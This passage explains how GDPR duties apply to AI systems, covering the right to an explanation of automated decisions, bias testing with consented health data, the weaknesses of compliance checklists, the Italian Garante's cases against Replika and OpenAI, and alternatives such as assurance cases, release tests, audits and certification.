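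In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The customer asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached the result. The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and clearly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Telling the customer how much different data would have changed the result could be enough, but handing over a complex formula would not. If the company claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must give that information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

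| An explanation must contain | It need not contain |
|---|---|
| Which of the person's data the system used | The model's weights or source code |
| How those data affected this result | A description of every step in the calculation |
| The method the company actually applied | A general account of how such models work, which is not enough on its own |
| Wording that the person can understand | A mathematical formula |

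Suppose the insurer refuses an application for car insurance because of data from its driving app. An adequate explanation might read: "We used your driving data from the past six months. Hard braking counted most. You braked hard 14 times per 100 km, and we would have accepted you at nine or fewer." An engineer can test the last sentence by running the same application with nine hard brakes per 100 km, which the system must accept, and again with ten, which it must refuse. A few applicants should also read the explanation and say in their own words why the insurer refused them, because no program can confirm that people understand it.

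The test must use the version of the model that made the decision, since fine-tuning can change which data affect the model's output. The insurer must therefore keep that version and the applicant's data long enough to answer a request, which is in tension with its duty to delete data it no longer needs.

Explanations are harder to produce when a language model makes the decision. The engineer has to run each variation many times, because the same input can produce different answers. The Court requires the company to explain the method it actually applied, so asking the model for its reasons is not enough.

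### When one duty works against another

Differential privacy can conflict with minimisation. Staab and colleagues point out that training with differential privacy takes more data to reach the same performance, so a team that improves its result on one can worsen its result on the other.

Testing for bias creates a sharper conflict. Suppose the insurer suspects that its assistant gives worse answers to customers with a disability. To check, it needs to know which customers have one, but it has no other use for that health data. Collecting the data would go against minimisation but support fairness, which is also a principle in Article 5.

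The EDPB accepts that a company may use personal data to avoid bias if this is clearly part of the stated purpose and other data, such as synthetic or anonymous data, would not work. It also cites the AI Act's special rules on using sensitive data to detect and correct bias in high-risk systems. The insurer can't assume that those rules cover a support assistant, so it asks for volunteers and obtains their explicit consent.

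The number of volunteers determines what the test can find. If each asks one question and the assistant answers 81% of them correctly, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence level is:

1.96 × √(0.81 × 0.19 ÷ number of volunteers)

| Volunteers | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 25 | ±15 percentage points |
| 100 | ±8 percentage points |
| 400 | ±4 percentage points |

The assistant answers 91% of questions correctly for customers in general. With 25 volunteers, the insurer could not tell a serious ten-point gap from that figure apart from chance. With 100 it probably could, and 400 would give a much more precise estimate. Simply collecting as little data as possible would therefore make the test too small to detect a serious gap. The insurer should first decide how small a gap it needs to detect, then collect enough data to detect it.

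If the catalogue recorded only the result, a later reviewer might see 400 people's health data and report a breach of minimisation. The entry should instead show both duties and the reasons for the choice:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Duties in conflict | Minimisation and the protection of health data, against fairness |
| Purpose | To find out whether the assistant answers disabled customers less accurately |
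| Options rejected | No test; invented conversations, which may not resemble how these customers write; 100 volunteers, which could miss a gap of five points |
| Choice | 400 volunteers with explicit consent |
| Accepted cost | The insurer holds 400 people's health data for 60 days. Volunteers may differ from other disabled customers, and the test may miss gaps smaller than four points |
| Limits on use | Separate storage, no access for staff who set premiums, and no use in training |
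| Approved by | The head of legal, after advice from the data protection officer |
| Acceptance test | An attempt to open the data from a premium-setting account fails. After 60 days, a search finds no volunteer's health data |
| Review | Before the next bias test, or earlier if the law changes |

The software can enforce the 60 days and the limits on access, but a person has to decide whether finding a five-point gap justifies asking 300 more people about their health. The entry therefore records who made that decision.

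## Judging compliance and the limits of checklists

The catalogue entry for the insurer's bias test requires that staff who set premiums cannot open the volunteers' health data. Somebody still has to find out whether that is true. Many companies use a checklist for this, with a line to tick for each duty. But a tick can stand for three different findings: a document exists, a control exists, or the control works on the running system. (A control is any measure meant to prevent or correct a breach, such as a deletion function or a lawyer's review.)

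Take the line "erasure process in place" for the insurer's assistant:

| Finding | What the reviewer has seen | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A document exists | An erasure procedure with an owner, a date and the head of legal's approval | Nobody has built what it describes |
| A control exists | The deletion function and the list of services registered to receive its messages | The retrieval store is not on the list, so it keeps the customer's claims notes |
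| The control works on the running system | A test customer's records gone three days after approval, and a live assistant trained without them | The next release, or a copy in a place nobody tested |

A lawyer can check the document in a few minutes, but testing the live system takes at least three days because the insurer allows its software that long to delete data. A reviewer who is short of time will be tempted to stop early, and the completed checklist will look the same as if they had finished the test.

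Retraining can also make a correct tick wrong. Suppose all three findings are true on 8 April 2027, when the insurer releases the assistant it retrained without the four conversations about the burst pipe. For the next release, on 8 June, an engineer builds the training set from a file exported in February, which still contains those conversations. The procedure hasn't changed and the deletion software still works, but the new assistant has been trained on the erased conversations, so the tick is no longer correct. Each tick should therefore carry a date and a model version.

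### What practitioners report

Two 2026 studies examined how people who build machine-learning systems in the EU handle data rules. Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality*, surveyed 185 practitioners in 24 EU countries, starting in November 2024. Missing documentation was the second most common data problem, affecting 41% of respondents, just behind missing values at 43%. When asked why they dealt with data problems, 68% mentioned model performance.

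The survey also shows why the existence of a control is weak evidence that it works. Respondents who used privacy-enhancing technologies were more likely to report unsolved privacy problems, with a correlation of 0.53, where 1 is a perfect match. Teams probably adopt these technologies where the problems are worst, so Wang and colleagues don't conclude that the technologies are useless. But a reviewer who ticks "privacy technology in use" could easily be assessing a team whose privacy problem remains.

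Practitioners who worked with a legal team were familiar with an average of 3.81 aspects of data protection, such as consent management, compared with 1.94 for those who did not. The researchers call this collaboration "transformative", but the survey can't show that it caused the difference, because companies may assign lawyers to projects where the staff already know the rules.

The same four researchers interviewed 14 practitioners between April and December 2025 for *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do*. Each interview lasted about an hour, and most participants also discussed hypothetical situations, such as preparing for an audit. Participants generally knew the GDPR but were unsure how to turn its principles into daily tasks, or whose job that was. One said that the data team had expected the legal department to review certain procedures, while the legal department thought the data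 team was controlling them.

Data lineage, the record of where data came from and what happened to it on the way into a model, was often incomplete. One engineer's team drew lineage diagrams only when something went wrong. Another participant joked that reconstructing a dataset's history would mean chasing five teams and seven tools. These gaps affect erasure. Participants explained that after they deleted a record from the main table, traces remained in old training sets, temporary extracts and derived features (values calculated from the original data).

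Audit evidence had similar gaps. Participants could produce accuracy checks and some bias tests, but many admitted they could not connect them into one account from data collection to deployment. One participant spent weeks each year writing a 200-page compliance report that explained the technical work in plain language.

Both studies rely on what people said about their work. The survey spread through professional contacts, so its percentages may not hold for the whole industry, and it deliberately included no question about whether anyone had broken the law. The interviewers did not inspect any systems, and only one of their 14 participants worked at a company with fewer than 500 employees. The studies agree, but they share authors and much of their framework, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. They are good evidence of how lineage and documentation break down, but they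 don't show how often a documented control fails.

Older interview studies suggest that developers and privacy experts also mean different things by privacy. For *Privacy by Designers* (2018), Hadar, Hasson and colleagues interviewed 27 software developers and found that they tended to think of privacy in terms of data security, and so focused mainly on threats from outsiders. An engineer at the insurer who thought this way might encrypt the training conversations and consider the job done, although encryption does not limit what the insurer itself does with them. For *Designing Without Privacy* (2018), the legal scholar Ari Waldman interviewed engineers, lawyers and privacy professionals. Chief privacy officers had described ambitious privacy programmes to earlier researchers, but Waldman found that these had hardly reached the people who designed the products.

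### Two Italian cases

Regulators can examine a company's actual practices as well as its documents, and Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, has done so with two American AI companies. One of them, Luka, runs Replika, a chatbot that acts as a virtual friend, therapist or romantic partner. The Garante restricted the service in February 2023, and its *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025) sets out its findings.

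Luka submitted an undated, unsigned data protection impact assessment. In it, Luka cited legitimate interest as the legal basis for developing the model but did not work through the three-step test. Without a date, the assessment could not prove that Luka had chosen a legal basis before February 2023, and the authority found that Luka had not.

The age checks failed in a different way at each stage. Luka said its app had kept out under-18s even before the authority stepped in, but the authority found that sign-up had asked only for a name, an email address and a gender. Luka then added an age gate, with a 24-hour wait so that a child who had been refused could not immediately try again with a new date of birth. When the authority tested it, users could avoid the wait by opening a private browser window and giving another email address. They could also change their date of birth after signing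 up, so a child who had lied to get in could enter their real age and keep using the service.

The authority gave Luka 30 days to correct the age checks and the remaining faults in its privacy policy. In a press release, the authority said it had fined Luka €5 million and announced a separate investigation into how Luka trained its model. Luka has appealed, and the authority's website lists the appeal as pending.

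The case against OpenAI began with a bug that, on 20 March 2023, showed ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the authority restricted the service ten days later, then suspended the restriction on nine conditions. One was a tool for correcting false statements about people, or for erasing their data if correction was technically impossible. OpenAI replied that people could use an online form or an email address, and that it was still researching how to make corrections. A reviewer could have ticked "correction process in place" because the form existed, even though OpenAI had not yet worked out how to correct the statements.

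OpenAI also supplied an impact assessment dated 19 May 2023. Its first draft was from 24 February, almost three months after ChatGPT's launch. In November 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million, alleging, among other things, that OpenAI had not shown that it identified a legal basis for training before it started using personal data.

On 18 March 2026 the Court of Rome (Tribunale di Roma (2026)) annulled that decision because the Italian authority, the Garante, was no longer competent to decide the case. Under the GDPR, the authority in the country of a company's main EU establishment normally leads on cross-border cases. Ireland's authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that establishment in February 2024, nine months before the fine, so the Garante should have sent the case to Ireland. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before that recognition,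 but the court found no legal basis for the distinction.

The court did not consider OpenAI's other nine grounds of appeal, so its judgment neither confirms nor refutes the allegations about training. In *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026), ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up those allegations. The judgment is from a court of first instance, and there seem to be no reports of a further appeal. Garante Privacy has temporarily removed the annulled decision from its website.

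Neither case is a settled precedent, but the Replika tests are a useful model. The investigators used the service as a determined child would, rather than checking that an age gate existed. The insurer's testers could use the assistant as a customer would who has asked for erasure and suspects that it still remembers them.

### The case against checklists

The best-known criticism comes from research on employment law. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how American employers responded after Congress banned job discrimination in 1964. The law was vague about what employers had to do, so they wrote anti-discrimination policies and set up complaint procedures and equal opportunity offices. In *Working Law* (2016), Edelman argues that judges gradually came to treat these structures as evidence of compliance, often without asking whether they reduced discrimination. She calls this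 symbolic compliance, and in effect it let employers help define what the law required of them.

Waldman's *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2020) argues that compliance documents are taking the place of protecting people's data. Companies produce policies, impact assessments and audit records, and software vendors sell tools they say will generate these documents. Compliance staff then come to see following the law as a way to limit the company's legal risk.

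The GDPR allows this to some extent, because Article 83 requires authorities to consider an approved certification when they decide on a fine. Still, Edelman's evidence comes from American courts and employers, so while it supports the claim that paperwork can acquire legal weight, it can't show how well European companies protect data. Waldman's interviews are closer to the subject, but they record how people work, not how often controls fail. The Replika decision is a counterexample, because the authority tested the age gate itself and gave Luka no credit for an assessment that proved nothing. But the decision provides little evidence about the many companies that no regulator has investigated.

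Impact assessments are useful, but they can become paperwork. An assessment is due before processing begins, while the company can still change the design. Luka's was undated, and OpenAI's first draft came after the launch. OpenAI disputed that the GDPR already applied to it at launch, and the court left the question open. Two cases can't establish how common late or undated assessments are. But a complete-looking assessment is now weak evidence of careful thought, since language models can write one in minutes. The insurer's reviewer should ask which design decision the assessment changed. If it led the team to replace customer numbers with codes before training, the reviewer can check the training set for the codes.

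The strongest objection to checklists for AI systems is that they record one moment, while the model keeps changing. A compliance specialist interviewed for *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* described teams that felt "free to do whatever we want" between a legal team's initial approval and the next major review. Other interviewees said that a small update, such as adding one data source or using a longer history, could change the legal basis or the retention period. Their tools recorded the technical change but not its legal effect. Article 35(11) of the GDPR requires a company to review, where necessary and at least when the risk changes, whether its processing still matches the impact assessment.

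### The case for checklists

Practitioners ask for checklists. Several of the 14 interviewees wanted standard templates or lists to guide them, and 68 of the 185 survey respondents wanted their tools to include regulatory compliance features, one fewer than chose the most popular option. Madaio, Stark and colleagues (2020), in *Co-Designing Checklists to Understand Organizational Challenges and Opportunities around Fairness in AI*, worked with 48 practitioners on a fairness checklist. They found that such a list could turn improvised checks into a routine and strengthen the position of individual employees who raise concerns. These studies are evidence of demand for checklists, but none tested whether teams that have one build more lawful systems.

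The argument that checklists make reviews more consistent has more support. In the experiments on ambiguity and on writing law as code, people who read the same provision often reached different conclusions, so reviewers without a checklist would probably check different things. With a checklist, they ask the same questions, but they can still accept different answers if an item is vague. Reviewers would judge "Erasure process in place" more consistently if it read "attach the result of the erasure test for the current release, dated after the last retraining".

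Small companies may benefit most from checklists. Wang and colleagues found that practitioners at larger companies were more involved in data compliance, and some interviewees said that only large organisations could afford to build their own tools. A company with ten employees and no lawyer might never think about its backups unless they were on a checklist. A checklist is therefore a plausible minimum for small firms, but these studies did not test this idea and included few people from such firms.

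Regulators also rely on standard questions because they cannot inspect every system. A questionnaire can reveal that a procedure is missing, as the 2025 exercise on erasure did for backups, but a "yes" answer doesn't prove that the procedure works.

Written answers also give investigators something specific to test. Luka told the Italian authority that a child would have to wait 24 hours before trying again, and the technical checks disproved this, among other claims. If Luka had promised only "appropriate age checks", the failure would have been harder to establish. This is a good reason to keep checklists, provided each line makes a claim that someone could prove wrong.

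### Alternatives and their costs

#### Structured arguments

Engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power often have to argue in writing that a system is safe. The document, called a safety case or assurance case, starts with a main claim and divides it into smaller claims. Each smaller claim needs evidence, and the engineers state their assumptions. A reviewer can then challenge one step without rejecting the whole document. For the insurer, the claim "the software deletes claims notes" would cite a test result, and that result would identify the version tested.

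The main drawbacks of an assurance case are the time it takes to write the argument and the work of updating it after each change. The people writing it may also collect only evidence that supports their conclusion. Charles Haddon-Cave's *The Nimrod Review* (2009), which examined the loss of a British military aircraft with 14 people on board, found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work largely as paperwork. An assurance case can therefore become as symbolic as a checklist. One safeguard is to have someone outside the project look for evidence against each claim.

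#### Tests at every retraining

Wang and colleagues recommend building checks into the release process so that the software blocks a model's deployment if its quality or compliance results get worse. The insurer could run its three-day erasure test in the week between the data cut-off and the release. It could also compare the training list with every erasure it has approved, which would have caught the old February file before the June release.

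Someone has to maintain these tests and investigate false alarms. When a test blocks a release, the person who can override it may also be pressured to do so. One interviewee, asked about a model that worked badly for some groups, said that "the business still wants the model live". The insurer should therefore record who approved each override and why. Even if nobody overrides a test, it covers only the problems its author thought of.

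#### Independent audit

An outside auditor can question things the team takes for granted and has less reason to protect the release date. However, the insurer chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again. The auditor also needs access to real erasure cases, so one more organisation handles customers' data.

Audits usually rely on samples, which have the same limits here as in a review of extracted requirements. If the insurer receives 360 erasure requests a year and the auditor finds no errors in a random sample of 30, the insurer could still have mishandled more than 30 of the 360.

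#### Certification

Under Articles 42 and 43 of the GDPR, a data protection authority or an accredited body can certify that particular processing operations meet approved criteria. Certification is voluntary and lasts for up to three years, and the company remains responsible for complying with the law. Customers and business partners may find a certificate easier to use than a long technical report, but the company must pay for the assessment and for keeping the certificate.

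If the insurer retrained its assistant every two months, it would release 18 versions in three years. A certificate based on inspecting the first version would be very weak evidence about the last. The certifier would do better to examine the release process, including whether a failed erasure test really stops a release.

### A short argument for the insurer

The insurer could replace the line "erasure process in place" with this main claim: when the law requires it to erase a customer's data, it deletes the data from every place it holds them and keeps them out of the assistant's next training run. Five smaller claims support it:

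| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The catalogue states the duty correctly | A lawyer's comparison of ERA-1.1 with the whole GDPR, and the approved reading of "without undue delay" | A new judgment, or a missed exception |
| **The inventory lists every place that holds customers' data (weakest link)** | A test message that an engineer followed through the system | A copy that the test message never reached |
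| The software deletes data from every listed place | The test customer's results for the current release, including a restored backup | A change to the system since the test |
| The live assistant's fine-tuning used no erased conversations | A comparison of the training list with all approved erasures, and a check that the live weights came from that run | Conversations that no longer carry a customer number |
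| Staff decide on requests in time | Dates from real cases, including how long each waited with nobody working on it | Requests that staff never recorded |

The inventory is the weakest part of the evidence because most of the rest depends on it. The deletion test checks only the locations in the inventory, so if one is left out, the software leaves the data there and still passes. Practitioners who were interviewed had kept finding traces of deleted records in old datasets and extracts, which is a specific reason to doubt that the inventory is complete.

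If an analyst copied last year's conversations into a spreadsheet to study complaints, the test message would not reveal the copy, because the analyst made it before the test customer existed. The insurer can find such copies by using real requests. Before deleting anything, someone outside the assistant's team searches all the company's storage, including shared drives and the cloud provider's servers, for the customer's name and number. If either turns up somewhere missing from the inventory, the insurer can add that place before the next request.

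This search can miss copies too. If the analyst had removed the names and numbers, it would not find the spreadsheet, even though the story about the sister's wedding could still identify the customer. Until the insurer can find such copies, it should change "every place it holds them" in the main claim to "every place it knows of".
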